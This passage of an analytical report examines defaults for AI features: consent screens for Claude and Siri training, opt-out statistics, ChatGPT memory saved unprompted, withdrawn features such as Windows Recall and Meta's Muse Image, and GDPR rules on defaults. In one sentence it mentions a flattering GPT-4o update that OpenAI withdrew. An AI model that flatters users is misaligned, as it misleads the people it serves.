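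According to BGR, people who had not answered by the deadline had to make a choice before they could go on using Claude, so silence alone didn't enrol anyone. The Decoder's statement that anyone who didn't opt out by then would allow training is therefore not quite right. But the training switch was already on, so the screen didn't require an active choice to allow training. Anthropic's wording and Wheeler's each describe only one of these two features.

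Users also pressed the same "Accept" button to agree to the new terms, which they had to do to keep using Claude, and to confirm the switch's current setting. Someone who pressed it may have been thinking only about the terms, whereas people in the survey experiments saw a question on its own.

Leaving the training setting on also extended storage from 30 days to as much as five years. Anthropic says in *Updates to our consumer terms* that it won't train on conversations the user deletes, and that the 30-day period still applies to people who refuse training. The five-year period also covers feedback about Claude's answers. The change applies only to new or resumed chats, and it doesn't affect business, education or government customers. Users can change the setting later, but they can't withdraw data that Anthropic has already used for training.

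### Apple's two buttons

Apple asked a similar question a year later and designed the screen differently. Tsai (2026) collects the press reports in *Opting Into Training Siri AI and Apple Foundation Models*. Since 14 September 2026, Apple has asked people who turn on Siri AI whether they want to "improve Siri and Apple Intelligence", on a setup screen with the answers "Share Audio and Text" and "Not Now". Apple already collected this kind of data from people who agreed, but now it also uses the data to train its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features. It had previously told customers that it didn't need their data for this.

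On Claude's screen, people who pressed the button to continue also agreed to training unless they had first changed a setting. Apple's screen has a separate button for each answer, so refusing takes one press, just like agreeing. This is close to an active choice, though the reports don't specify whether Apple highlights one of the buttons.

It has weaknesses too. The option to decline is labelled "Not Now", which leaves Apple free to ask again. "Improve" is a vague word for training a model, and people who agree may not realise that reviewers can see or hear their data. If a commenter whom Tsai quotes is right, the iPhone software release that made data sharing opt-in also made Apple's AI features harder to refuse, because it removed the single switch for all of them and users now have to turn off each one separately.

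### How many people leave a default

Australia launched its national online health record, later called My Health Record, as an opt-in service in 2012. By mid-2018, about 6 million people had one, or roughly 24% of the population. The government then announced that everyone would get a record unless they opted out by 31 January 2019. About 2.5 million people opted out, which the agency in charge put at 9.9% of those eligible, so the share with a record rose to about 90%.

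That is a difference of 66 percentage points, much closer to the 75 in the worked example than to anything in the survey experiments. The two figures come from different years, with a lot of publicity in between, so the difference isn't a clean measurement of the default effect. But it suggests that a default can matter far more when people have to find a website or make a phone call to change it than when both answers are on the screen in front of them.

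Publicity also seems to affect how many people opt out. In 2016 the government had tried the opt-out version on about a million people in two regions, and 1.9% opted out. The national rate was five times as high, after months of news about security and about who might get access to the records. In England, patients can use the national data opt-out to stop the health service from using their confidential records for research and planning. More than a million people opted out in June 2021, when a plan to collect family doctors' records was in the news. By late 2021 the total was just over 3 million, or about 5% of registered patients.

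More people knew by the end of those weeks, but the software hadn't changed and most people's values probably hadn't either. This is evidence against reading the earlier, lower opt-out rates as approval. Still, about nine in ten Australians kept their record after the coverage, so many evidently didn't mind, or didn't mind enough to act.

Some of the people Facebook counted as having "opted in" to face recognition may never have changed the setting. In November 2021, when the company announced that it would shut the system down, it said that more than a third of its daily users had "opted in". It had 1.93 billion daily users at the time, so this means at least 640 million people. The setting had been off by default for new users since 2019, but when Facebook introduced it in 2017, it based people's initial setting on an older photo-tagging option that had been on by default.

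Unlike a default setting, Apple's tracking prompt requires people to choose. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to show a prompt with buttons to allow or refuse before tracking someone across other companies' apps and websites. In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry reported that about 4% of Americans allowed tracking, in a sample of some 2.5 million daily users. AppsFlyer, another analytics firm, later reported that about 46% of people worldwide who had seen the prompt allowed it. Fewer than half allowed tracking by either measure, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the firms had different client apps, covered different countries and counted different people.

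The table puts these figures next to two from a study of websites, which the next part explains.

| Setting | Starting position | What people ended up with | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian health record | Off | About 6 million of 25 million had one (24%) | Mid-2018 |
| Australian health record | On | About 2.5 million of 25.4 million opted out (9.9%) | January 2019 |
| English patient data for research and planning | On | Just over 3 million of about 61 million opted out (5%) | Late 2021 |
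| Facebook face recognition | On for many older accounts, off for new ones | More than a third of 1.93 billion daily users had it on | November 2021 |
| Apple's tracking prompt, US | None, the user must answer | About 4% of some 2.5 million users allowed tracking | May 2021 |
| AI-crawler block on IdoSell shops | On | 95.2% of 2,558 shops had it on | October 2026 |
| AI-crawler block on Squarespace sites | Off | 0.19% of live sites had it on | October 2026 |

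### Website owners and AI training

Outsiders usually can't see which settings people have. Websites are an exception, because site owners who don't want AI companies to train on their pages have to publish a signal that the companies' crawlers can read. *Who sets the consent signal?* checked 3,445,751 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites for this signal in October 2026 and found that 45,837 of them, or 1.3%, had opted out.

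Many of these owners did not choose to opt out themselves. Software companies that host shops and websites often add the signal for their customers, so an AI company can't assume that it reflects the owner's decision. These vendor defaults made up 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list, and between 15% and 20% on the other three. Most Czech and Slovak cases came from one company, Shoptet, which runs online shops. In archived copies of 25 of its shops, the signal appeared on 23 between August and September 2026, apparently because of one software update.

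The signal appeared on 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites when the vendor switched it on, and on at most 2.1% when the vendor only offered it. The default may not explain the whole difference, because these are different companies with different customers, and some owners surely want AI assistants to find their shop. The figures below 95% are also hard to interpret. About 60% of Czech Shoptet shops had the signal, about 1% explicitly allowed all uses, and the rest had no signal of either kind. Nobody knows why those shops had none, so they shouldn't be counted as having rejected the default.

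The range of 15% to 78% also depends on how the researchers found the sites. Their lists came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. Its crawler skips sites that block it, so the lists left out many owners who had chosen to opt out. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, vendor defaults made up 30% of the opt-outs instead of 71%, which is still a large share but smaller than in the main figures.

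Site owners are deciding about public pages, often for a business. Someone deciding about private messages has more at stake and might pay more attention. In both cases, though, a company has chosen a setting on a page that the person may never open.

### What ChatGPT saves without a request

No large AI developer appears to have published the share of its users who refuse training or turn memory off. For memory, the best substitute is data from ChatGPT histories that users donated to researchers. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 saved memory entries from 766 people, dated up to February 2026, and found that ChatGPT had saved just over 95% of them without a command to remember anything.

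Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, had already found almost the same share in a smaller, mostly American and European group. Of the 2,050 entries ChatGPT had saved, 84 (4%) followed a request. Both studies searched for words such as "remember", so they could have missed some of the same requests. The command to remember something isn't obscure, since 25 of the 80 donors had used it at least once.

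OpenAI designed ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked, and tells users that it may do so. The company also says it has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user requests it. But Dash and colleagues found that 7% of saved entries contained data in the categories that European law protects most strictly, most often health data. The 7% is approximate because a language model labelled the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

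Zaman and Hoque's health figures are less reliable. Their model marked 41% of memory entries as disclosing health information. It also gave 82% of entries the lowest risk score, which was meant only for text with no personal health data, so the two figures can't both be right. The 95% figure doesn't depend on these labels.

That figure is a share of entries, so a person with 200 of them counts 200 times. It doesn't measure how many people accept memory or know that it exists. Of the 1,057 donors in Zaman and Hoque's group, 291 had no entries, which puts a rough upper limit of 28% on the share who had memory off the whole time. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 291 may never have typed anything that ChatGPT saved.

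The researchers also tried the product themselves and found that the "memory updated" notice didn't appear every time.

### Why the same opt-out rate can mean opposite things

Suppose a company reports that 5% of its users have switched a feature off. That share is the product of three others:

opt-out rate = s × r × c

Here s is the share of users who know about the setting, r is the share of those who want the feature off, and c is the share of those who manage to switch it off. Three companies with invented numbers could all report 5%:

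- At the first, everyone knows about the setting, 5% object, and all of them succeed. Most users approve, or at least don't mind.
- At the second, only 10% know. Half of them object and all of those succeed. Most users are ignorant of the setting.
- At the third, half of all users know and half of those object, but only one in five of them finds the switch.

If the people who don't know would feel the same as those who do, half the users of the second and third companies would prefer the feature off. The 5% figure is the same for all three companies, but only the first could fairly use it to defend having the feature on by default.

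Real products differ in all three respects. News coverage raised s in Australia and England. The bundling in Gmail lowers r, since people who dislike the AI may still want their flights in the calendar. Design affects c. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 recent AI-related interface changes from 53 programs and apps. They found that companies gave AI features bright colours and the best positions but tended to make the setting that stops training on users' data hard to find, if it existed. On the social network X, turning off this training took five steps. The examples came from the researchers' own apps, friends and social media, so they can't be used to estimate how common this is.

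A low opt-in rate is also hard to interpret. When 0.19% of Squarespace sites use the setting to object to AI training, nearly all the owners may be happy for AI companies to train on their pages or may not know they can object. In the survey by Kwesi and colleagues, 14% of emotional-support users said they had opted out of training, which doesn't settle the question either. But surveys can ask people what they know, which a count of settings can't reveal.

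### The figures that companies keep to themselves

The companies could work out much of s, r and c from records they already have or could easily collect. A server can log who opened a settings page and whether they changed anything. Someone who opened the page, read the explanation and kept the feature on has given far better evidence of approval than someone who never opened the page.

The missing figures for Claude are the share of people who pressed "Accept" with the training switch still on, how long they had the screen open, and how many later turned training off. If Anthropic had shown a random group the same screen with the switch off, the difference between the groups would have shown how much the default affects a real decision about private chats. Apple must know how many people chose each button for Siri AI. That figure would be easier to interpret than most because everyone who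 answers has seen the question.

Google has the data for the most informative comparison, between the shares of British and American accounts with smart features on. The countries differ in other ways, and British users may have answered a pop-up, but the product and much of the language are the same. If 85% of Americans and 80% of Britons had the features on, default-on would seem a fair guess at what people want, whereas a British figure of 15% would suggest that most people accept it only because nobody asked them.

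OpenAI could publish how many people have memory off, and how many have ever viewed their saved entries or deleted one. Outsiders are now less able to find this out. Zaman and Hoque report that in September 2026 OpenAI made a summary the standard view in place of the list of saved entries. As far as they know, the file users can download no longer includes the entries. Researchers who wanted to repeat either memory study on newer data would have no entries to count.

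## Case reports of features that were withdrawn or redesigned

Companies keep most of their figures on defaults private, but they have to explain a release that goes wrong in public. Company announcements, press reports and outside research usually show what the default was, who noticed the problem, how quickly the company responded and what it changed. It is much harder to find out how many people the feature exposed or whether anyone was harmed.

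### Windows Recall before its release

On 20 May 2024, Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows computers due on sale on 18 June. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, reads the text in it and adds it to a searchable record, so that users can find a web page or a slide from a vague description. The screenshots stay on the computer. Recall was on by default, and people who didn't want it had to turn it off through checkboxes, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Bows to Public Pressure, Disables Controversial Windows Recall by Default*.

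Recall's record picks up all kinds of sensitive data without the user deciding to store any of it. The Record's *Microsoft reverses course, makes Recall feature opt-in only after security backlash* cites deleted emails and disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, as examples. Recall could keep a disappearing message even though its sender, a bystander, has taken more care than most.

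Before the planned release, outside researchers found that Microsoft had protected the archive poorly and that malicious software running in the user's own account could read it. Kevin Beaumont, a security expert who used to work at Microsoft, automated the copying of the screenshots. Another researcher, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that extracted and displayed the data. James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, added further evidence.

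Microsoft had described Recall's screenshots as encrypted, but iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* calls the original database unencrypted. Both descriptions make sense if the encryption applied only to the disk as a whole. Disk encryption protects the data on a stolen laptop, but Windows unlocks the disk once the owner signs in, and any program the owner has been tricked into installing can then read the files. Keeping the screenshots off Microsoft's servers doesn't prevent this. Criminals already use malware to collect passwords from people's computers, and Recall would have given them a long record of everything on the screen.

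Microsoft had tested Recall on its own staff. Its *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024) reports that some testers liked finding things they had seen on the web, while others excluded certain apps or deleted their snapshots. This feedback is useful, but testers who enjoy searching a timeline have no particular reason to check how the computer stores it.

On 7 June, Microsoft announced that Recall would be opt-in, 18 days after unveiling the feature and 11 days before customers would have received it. Microsoft also encrypted the search index and set Windows to decrypt snapshots only after the user had signed in with Windows Hello, which recognises a face, fingerprint or PIN. On 13 June it removed Recall from the launch and said that volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme would get it first.

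No customer received Recall under its original default. The case is therefore a near miss, and almost no one was exposed, because experts examined the software before it went on sale.

The Recall case also shows why a default can't replace security. Making Recall opt-in reduces the number of people who run it, but not the risk to each of them. If Microsoft had changed only the default, people who liked the idea would have turned Recall on and got the same badly protected archive.

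### The redesign and the volunteer test

Microsoft had promised its volunteer testers, the Windows Insiders, a version of Recall in "the coming weeks", but took more than five months to release it. According to Microsoft's *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024), the company opened the test on 22 November to owners of computers with one make of processor, and on 6 December to owners of two others. Volunteers had to join the programme and then separately agree to save snapshots. Microsoft also invited security researchers to report flaws for payment through a bug bounty.

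The new version of Recall tried to recognise passwords, credit card details and identity numbers, and to discard any snapshot that contained them. Users could also exclude particular websites, but Microsoft warned in its list of known problems that Recall might still save an excluded site if it was open in a split screen or a sidebar. That is a serious fault for someone who had excluded their bank or a support forum, but a limited test allows faults like this to be fixed while few people are affected.

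General release began in late April 2025, about eleven months after the announcement. The rollout was gradual and reached people in the EU later, according to heise online's *Microsoft*. By the April release, Microsoft had rebuilt the storage around an isolated part of the computer's memory that holds the encryption keys.

The rules for workplaces also changed substantially. According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators, work computers managed by an employer don't have Recall unless the employer allows it. Even then, an administrator can't start saving snapshots on an employee's behalf, so the employee must choose to do so. This seems appropriate for a tool that records a person's screen.

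Other defaults in Recall protect privacy less. If a company's administrator sets no time limit, the computer keeps snapshots until they fill the space set aside for them, which is 25 GB on the smallest supported disk and 75 GB on a 512 GB one. So an employee who turns Recall on to find last week's slides also gets a much longer record. Parts of an excluded website can still appear in snapshots, for example in the browser's history. Since Windows Hello accepts a PIN, a partner who knows it may be able to look through the archive without malware.

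### What happened to Recall after its release

In March 2026, Hagenah reported a remaining weakness in Recall to Microsoft. He considered the encryption sound, but reported that once the user had unlocked Recall, malicious software in the same account could collect its contents from a less protected part of the system. He compared this to a titanium vault door set in a plasterboard wall. Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, four weeks after he submitted it, saying that the behaviour was within Recall's documented design and wasn't a vulnerability.

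Microsoft's position is defensible, because a program running as the user can generally do whatever the user can do, and the attack needs such a program to be there already. But iTnews also quotes Microsoft's description of the design, which was meant to restrict malware that waits for the user to sign in and then steals data. Someone who read that and turned Recall on could reasonably have expected more protection than they got. The redesign made theft harder, since an attacker now has to wait for the user to unlock the archive, but the archive still isn't safe on an infected computer.

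Microsoft seems to have been privately unhappy with Recall for other reasons. In early 2026, Windows Central's *You won* cited unnamed people familiar with Microsoft's plans who said the company thought Recall had failed in its current form, was looking for ways to develop the idea, and might drop the name. The report doesn't specify whether "failed" meant low use, bad publicity or something else. Microsoft has also described giving Recall to its own employees, which is hard to reconcile with considering it a failure, although the rollout and that judgment may date from different times.

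The case can't show whether opt-in caused Recall's reported failure. Few people may have turned Recall on because it was off by default, because the row in 2024 had put them off, or because they never wanted it. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the number of users. Hardware requirements also limit that number. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* puts the share of Windows 11 computers able to run Recall at below 10% in September 2026.

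In October 2026, TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* described a test version of a Microsoft app called Context Vault. People have to install it themselves and add each item by hand, so it collects nothing automatically. In November, the German news report *Windows 11* (2026) said Microsoft was apparently planning to roll out Recall further after some changes. If both reports are right, Microsoft is keeping the automatic version while testing one in which users choose each item.

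### Instagram accounts in AI images

On 7 July 2026, Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) announced an image generator. Users of Meta AI, the company's assistant, could type the name of a public Instagram account and get a picture based on that account's photos. This worked for any adult's public account unless the owner had turned the feature off. Meta didn't notify people when someone made an image of them, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

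Users had to request a picture, but the feature was on by default for the people depicted, who might never have opened Meta AI. Making it opt-in for users would not have protected those people. The talent agency CAA recognized this and demanded that Meta get clear, documented consent from the people whose likeness its tool used.

Typing a name is much easier than saving someone's photo and putting it into another image generator, though anyone could already have done that with these public photos. People who made an account public to sell pottery weren't agreeing to appear in strangers' pictures. Meta also said the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people, but many harmful pictures fall outside those categories. For example, a mundane, realistic image of someone at a party they claimed to have missed could cause a lot of trouble at home.

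Meta had advertised this feature. MacRumors' *Meta's New AI Image Tool Can Use Your Public Instagram Photos* (2026) drew attention to the default the next day, and Instagram creators posted videos showing how to switch it off. One had more than 3 million views, according to WIRED's *Please Stop Making Me Opt Out of AI*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members and all other Instagram users to opt out.

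Meta withdrew the feature on the afternoon of 10 July, about 77 hours after announcing it. The company told the press that the feature had "missed the mark", Bueno Rebolledo and Dey reported for Reuters in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*.

The number of people exposed is unknown. Meta hasn't disclosed how many images people made or how many accounts they used, as PPC Land's *Meta drops Instagram tagging tool preps Muse Image for advertisers* (2026) points out. Every public adult account that hadn't opted out was available, which must be a huge number, but far fewer people could have ended up in a picture. Withdrawing the feature also doesn't delete images that people had already saved.

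Meta removed the feature, although it could have made it opt-in instead. It kept the rest of Muse Image, and people can still upload photos of a particular person for the model to use. Presumably someone can still save a picture from a public account and upload it, so the removal makes using these pictures less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

### The box that made ChatGPT conversations searchable

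In 2025, ChatGPT users could create a link to a conversation and send it to somebody. The window for creating the link had an empty box labelled "Make this chat discoverable", with an explanation in smaller text underneath that ticking it allowed the chat to appear in web searches. This was opt-in, since a chat stayed out of web searches unless the user both created a link and ticked the box.

At the end of July 2025, the magazine Fast Company reported that a simple Google search found almost 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, including some about mental health, addiction and abuse. The links didn't include users' names, but some people had typed in enough to identify themselves. About a day later, OpenAI removed the option to make shared chats searchable and began asking search engines to take the pages down. Its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called it a short-lived experiment that gave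 people too many chances to share something by accident.

OpenAI withdrew the feature within a day but could not remove copies of the conversations that others had already made. A few days later, the news site 404 Media reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 conversations. Copies also remained in the Internet Archive, which stores old versions of web pages.

Nobody seems to have surveyed the people who ticked the "discoverable" box, so the share who misunderstood it is unknown. Some surely wanted an audience for a recipe or a prompt, but people describing abuse are unlikely to have wanted strangers to find the conversation through Google. Users could easily have thought that a conversation had to be "discoverable" for a friend with the link to open it. In the survey experiment by Chandrashekar and colleagues, many people seem to have misread "Do NOT notify me" in much the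 same way.

The opt-in requirement still protected nearly everyone. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time. If the researcher's collection was reasonably complete and every conversation came from a different person, about 1 user in 7,000 had a chat exposed. The damage would have been far greater if OpenAI had made chats searchable by default.

For people who reach the question, the protection depends on how clearly it is worded. If 10 million people create links and 1% of them tick the box by mistake, 100,000 private conversations end up on the open web. OpenAI could have detected such mistakes cheaply by having testers tick the box and then asking them who would be able to read the chat. If 5% of people misread the question, a test with 60 people has a 95% chance of including at least one who does, and 300 people are enough if 1% misread it.

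A few weeks earlier, Meta had a similar problem with its Meta AI app, which launched at the end of April 2025 with a public feed called Discover. Conversations were private by default, and users had to press "share" and then post to make them public. By mid-June, journalists had found medical questions, legal troubles and home addresses in the feed, sometimes under a recognisable name. The analytics firm Appfigures estimated that people had downloaded the app about 6.5 million times by then, but there is no count of mistaken posts. There is good evidence that people posted very private things, but weaker evidence on why, because some posts were obviously jokes.

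Meta kept the feed and added a warning that posts were public. This is a milder change than OpenAI's, and it depends on people reading the warning before they post. Meta doesn't appear to have published figures on whether fewer people posted private material afterwards.

### Who noticed, and how quickly companies reacted

Optery, a small company that gets customers' personal data removed from the web, changed its terms to let it send their data to OpenAI and turned this on for everyone by default. A privacy forum noticed the change and stopped recommending the service. Optery then made the transfer opt-in over a weekend, according to 404 Media's *Privacy Service Optery Faces Backlash After Plan to Send OpenAI User Data*.

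| Case | Starting position | Known exposure | Who raised the problem | First change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Recall | On | No customers under the original default | Outside security researchers | Opt-in and more encryption, 18 days after the announcement |
| Instagram accounts in Muse Image | On for the person depicted | Unpublished | Creators, a union and privacy groups | Withdrawal, about 77 hours after launch |
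| Searchable ChatGPT chats | Off | Nearly 100,000 chats in one collection | Journalists | Removal, about a day after the first big report |
| Meta AI's Discover feed | Off | Unpublished | Journalists and users | A warning, within days of wide coverage |
| Optery's transfers to OpenAI | On | Unpublished | A privacy forum | Opt-in, over a weekend |

These companies acted within days or weeks once a problem was in the news. The delay before anyone notices a problem is longer and more worrying. PPC Land describes a case from June 2026 in which Meta had automatically enrolled the American outdoor retailer REI in an AI tool that alters advertisements. The tool deformed a picture of a bicycle, and the advertisement ran on Instagram for about a week before REI's marketing team noticed. This fault was in plain sight of professionals looking after their own advertising, so a less visible one could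 easily last much longer.

Outsiders reported the problem in all five cases in the table. Companies may also find their own mistakes, but successful internal checks rarely appear in the public record because nobody writes an article about a leak that an engineer catches and the company fixes before launch.

These cases give little support to the argument that a company needs a default-on release to learn about its mistakes. A handful of experts found Recall's design flaw without help from customers. People objected to the Instagram feature because of what Meta said it would do, so Meta probably learned very little from three days of public use that it couldn't have learned by talking to a few photographers and actors. Finding the problem with the ChatGPT box did require ordinary people to misread it, but a few hundred would have been enough.

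A supporter of default-on release can fairly reply that harms so rare and scattered that it takes millions of users to detect them seldom make the news, so their absence from these five cases proves nothing. Faults that do make the news tend to be visible to many people at once, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

A public reversal may also leave the default unchanged. Which?'s *Facebook and Instagram plans to use UK posts to train AI models* reports that Meta paused a plan to train AI on British users' posts, then prepared to go ahead after giving people more time to object. People who had already objected didn't have to do so again. This was a real improvement for users who were paying attention, but anyone who did nothing was still included by default.

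### The releases that nobody writes about

Public cases are a badly skewed sample of AI features. A feature becomes one when it annoys enough people, when a researcher can test it from outside or when the company is famous. OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated one day after Meta's launch. An AI system wrote its summary, which also applies the accusation to Muse Video, a model that Meta then described as still in development. Counting entries in such a database mostly measures press coverage.

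Many default-on features never cause this sort of trouble. One example is Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, released in October 2024, which helps people find their photos of landmarks. The phone picks out what might be a landmark and sends Apple an encrypted numerical description of that part of the picture. Apple's server compares the description with a list of landmarks without decrypting it, and a relay hides the phone's internet address. About two months later, a developer, Jeff Johnson, drew wide attention to the setting. He objected that Apple hadn't asked users first, but he hadn't found a leak. Apple kept the feature, and there is no publicly known case of harm from it.

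The main public scandal about Gmail's older smart features rested on a misunderstanding about training. WIRED mentions other settings that companies turned on without asking, including an "Ask Gemini" bar in Google Docs and a Facebook feature that tracks the websites people visit inside the app. These irritated the writer, who switched off the Gemini bar, but they haven't led to withdrawals like Meta's.

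Unlike the five cases, these quiet default-on releases did not end in public failure. They are not evidence that default-on is safe, however, because victims rarely report harm.

The default itself also affects which features become cases. Take the inbox assistant from the worked example, with 200 victims a year if it is opt-in and 950 if it is default-on. Suppose each victim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of setting off a news story. The chance of at least one story in a year is then

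1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 18% for the opt-in version

1 − 0.999^950 ≈ 61% for the default-on version

If 100 companies released each version, about 18 of the opt-in releases and 61 of the default-on releases would make the news within a year. The risk to each user is the same in both versions, but someone who counted the stories would conclude that default-on features are more than three times as dangerous to use. The count would also understate the difference in total harm, because default-on harms nearly five times as many people here (a ratio of 950 to 200).

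Case reports are also biased in the other direction, because an opt-in feature that few people turn on can be dangerous for years without attracting a journalist or researcher. Recall drew scrutiny because Microsoft wanted it on every new machine in the range. A small company's opt-in screen recorder with the same flaw might have gone on sale without anyone examining it.

A sample drawn from launches would be fairer than one drawn from scandals. A researcher could take the 30 AI products that Kochar and colleagues reviewed, list every feature each one added in a given year along with its default, and follow all of them for several years. The list would include features that worked, features that companies quietly changed and features that nobody used, so the researcher could calculate what share were withdrawn.

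## What European and British data protection law says about defaults

No European or British law requires companies to make every AI feature opt-in. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR regulates each purpose for which a company uses personal data, and one feature can use the same data for several purposes. A company that launches an inbox assistant therefore has to justify each use of the mail separately, and may need opt-in for one use but only an opt-out for another.

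### A legal ground for each use

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, a company needs at least one of six legal grounds to process personal data. The three most likely to apply to a commercial AI feature are consent, a contract with the person, and legitimate interest. The other three, which are a legal duty, a public task and the protection of someone's life, rarely apply.

Relying on consent means using opt-in or an active choice. The contract ground covers only processing that is indispensable to delivering what the person signed up for. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice read this ground narrowly and doubted that a social network needs personalised content to function. Email works without AI summaries, so the contract ground is a poor fit for adding them to existing accounts. It fits better when somebody downloads an app made only to summarise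 email.

Legitimate interest is the ground that allows opt-out. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this ground that the GDPR doesn't rank it below consent. But the guidelines also warn companies not to choose legitimate interest automatically because it looks less demanding.

### Stricter rules for health, sexuality and politics

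Article 9 prohibits companies from processing "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. The list covers health, sex life and sexual orientation, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. It does not include bank balances, location or private messages in themselves, although unlisted data can be more dangerous to leak than listed data, as with a person's address compared with their blood type.

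A company that processes someone's health data needs both a ground under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. The two exceptions most relevant to AI features are explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". Legitimate interest is not an exception under Article 9.

The Court of Justice has interpreted special-category data broadly. In 2022 it ruled that a partner's name can count if it reveals someone's sexual orientation, so the category includes inferences. In the 2023 Meta case it held that if a company collects a mixed set of data without separating them, one sensitive item is enough for the prohibition to apply to the set, even if the company wasn't looking for sensitive information. In 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even when the medicines needed no prescription.

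An inbox full of pharmacy receipts and appointment letters clearly contains special-category data. But a very strict reading of the GDPR would also make ordinary webmail legally doubtful, since providers already store those letters without asking for explicit consent. One answer is that the provider only stores the mail on the user's behalf, and the GDPR doesn't apply to a person's own private correspondence. That argument is much weaker once the provider uses the mail for its own purposes, such as training a model.

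### Why Article 25 doesn't simply require opt-in

Article 25(2) of the GDPR requires a company to process, by default, only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the company collects, what it does with them, how long it keeps them and who can see them. In guidelines from 2020, the EDPB described a default as the preselected value of a setting and told companies to pick values that allow only the processing strictly necessary for a lawful purpose.

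Which data Article 25 lets an assistant use by default depends on the purpose. An assistant that summarises each incoming email has to read each one, and Article 25 doesn't prevent that from being the default, though it does prevent the assistant from also reading the user's photos by default. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has told companies that data protection by default doesn't mean a "default to off" solution, and that what they must do depends on the risks.

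A company could try to exploit this by choosing a purpose so broad that everything becomes necessary, such as "improving your experience with AI". The GDPR limits this by requiring purposes to be specific and explicit, and each purpose still needs its own legal ground. Article 25 is therefore more useful for limiting data processing beyond what a feature needs than for challenging the feature itself. For example, an employer that lets Recall's snapshots accumulate until the disk space runs out would struggle to show that it needs them all.

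Article 25 comes close to requiring opt-in before personal data is made public. A company must not make the data accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the person does something to allow it. The Irish regulator fined Instagram €405 million in 2022, partly for making teenagers' accounts public by default. ChatGPT's "discoverable" box and Meta AI's public feed required users to act, so they are harder to fault under this rule, even though some users misunderstood what they were doing.

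### The pre-ticked box in Planet49

In September 2013, the German company Planet49 ran an online lottery with two tick boxes under the entry form. To take part, people had to tick the first box, which gave sponsors permission to contact them with offers. The second box was already ticked and gave an analytics company permission to track their browsing with cookies. A federation of consumer organisations sued the company.

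The Court of Justice ruled in October 2019 that the pre-ticked box didn't produce valid consent. Consent requires active behaviour, and a company can't tell whether someone who left a tick in place had read the text beside it or even noticed the box. The survey experiments described earlier mostly support the court's doubts.

A preselected toggle can't produce consent in Europe either, but Planet49 covers only what counts as consent. On Claude's 2025 screen, for example, the training switch was already on when users pressed "Accept". If a company using such a screen relied on consent, that click wouldn't count as consent under Planet49. If it relied on legitimate interest, it wouldn't need consent, and the switch would be an opt-out shown early. The same screen can therefore be unlawful on one legal ground and possibly lawful on another, and the company usually states which ground it relies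 on in a privacy policy that few users read.

For consent to be valid, people must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it, and companies generally have to let them consent to each purpose separately. Gmail's switch is open to challenge because it bundles AI summaries with calendar entries for flights.

### How legitimate interest permits opt-out

A company that relies on legitimate interest, for example to train a model on users' mail to improve its summaries, must pass three tests. The EDPB tells companies to work through and document these tests before the processing starts.

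- It needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real at present. Better summaries would probably qualify, but a vague hope of finding some use for the data later would not.
- It must need the data. If it could reasonably do the job just as well in a way that intrudes less, it can't rely on this ground. If invented emails or mail from 50,000 volunteers would improve the summaries just as much, the company can't use everybody's mail.
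- The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. This depends on things like how the processing affects them, what they could reasonably expect, and which safeguards the company adds. Few people expect their email provider to train a model on a letter from their oncologist.

The second test resembles the sample-size problem discussed earlier. If a company can find the faults it is looking for with data from 300,000 representative users, it has a weak argument that it needs data from 95 million.

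Article 21 gives people a right to object, but it is weaker than a setting that turns the feature off. The person has to give grounds relating to their particular situation, and the company may continue if it can show compelling grounds that override theirs. Only an objection to direct marketing is unconditional. Someone hiding from a violent ex-partner has a strong case under this rule, but someone who just dislikes having their data used this way may not.

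In December 2024, at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) issued Opinion 28/2024 on how the GDPR applies to AI models. It accepted that legitimate interest can support both developing and using a model, depending on the case, and gave a chatbot that assists users as an example of an acceptable interest. It also listed safeguards that can allow a company to rely on legitimate interest where people's rights would otherwise outweigh it. These include an unconditional opt-out offered before training starts, and a delay between collecting the data and using them, so that people have time to object before their data are used to train the model.

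Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data from it is insignificant. Unlawful training can also make a company's later use of the model unlawful. *A view from Brussels*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the opinion as one source practitioners could cite for their assumption that they could rely on legitimate interest for training. That assumption is weakest for special-category data, which the EDPB did not analyse in any detail.

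### Meta's training on public posts

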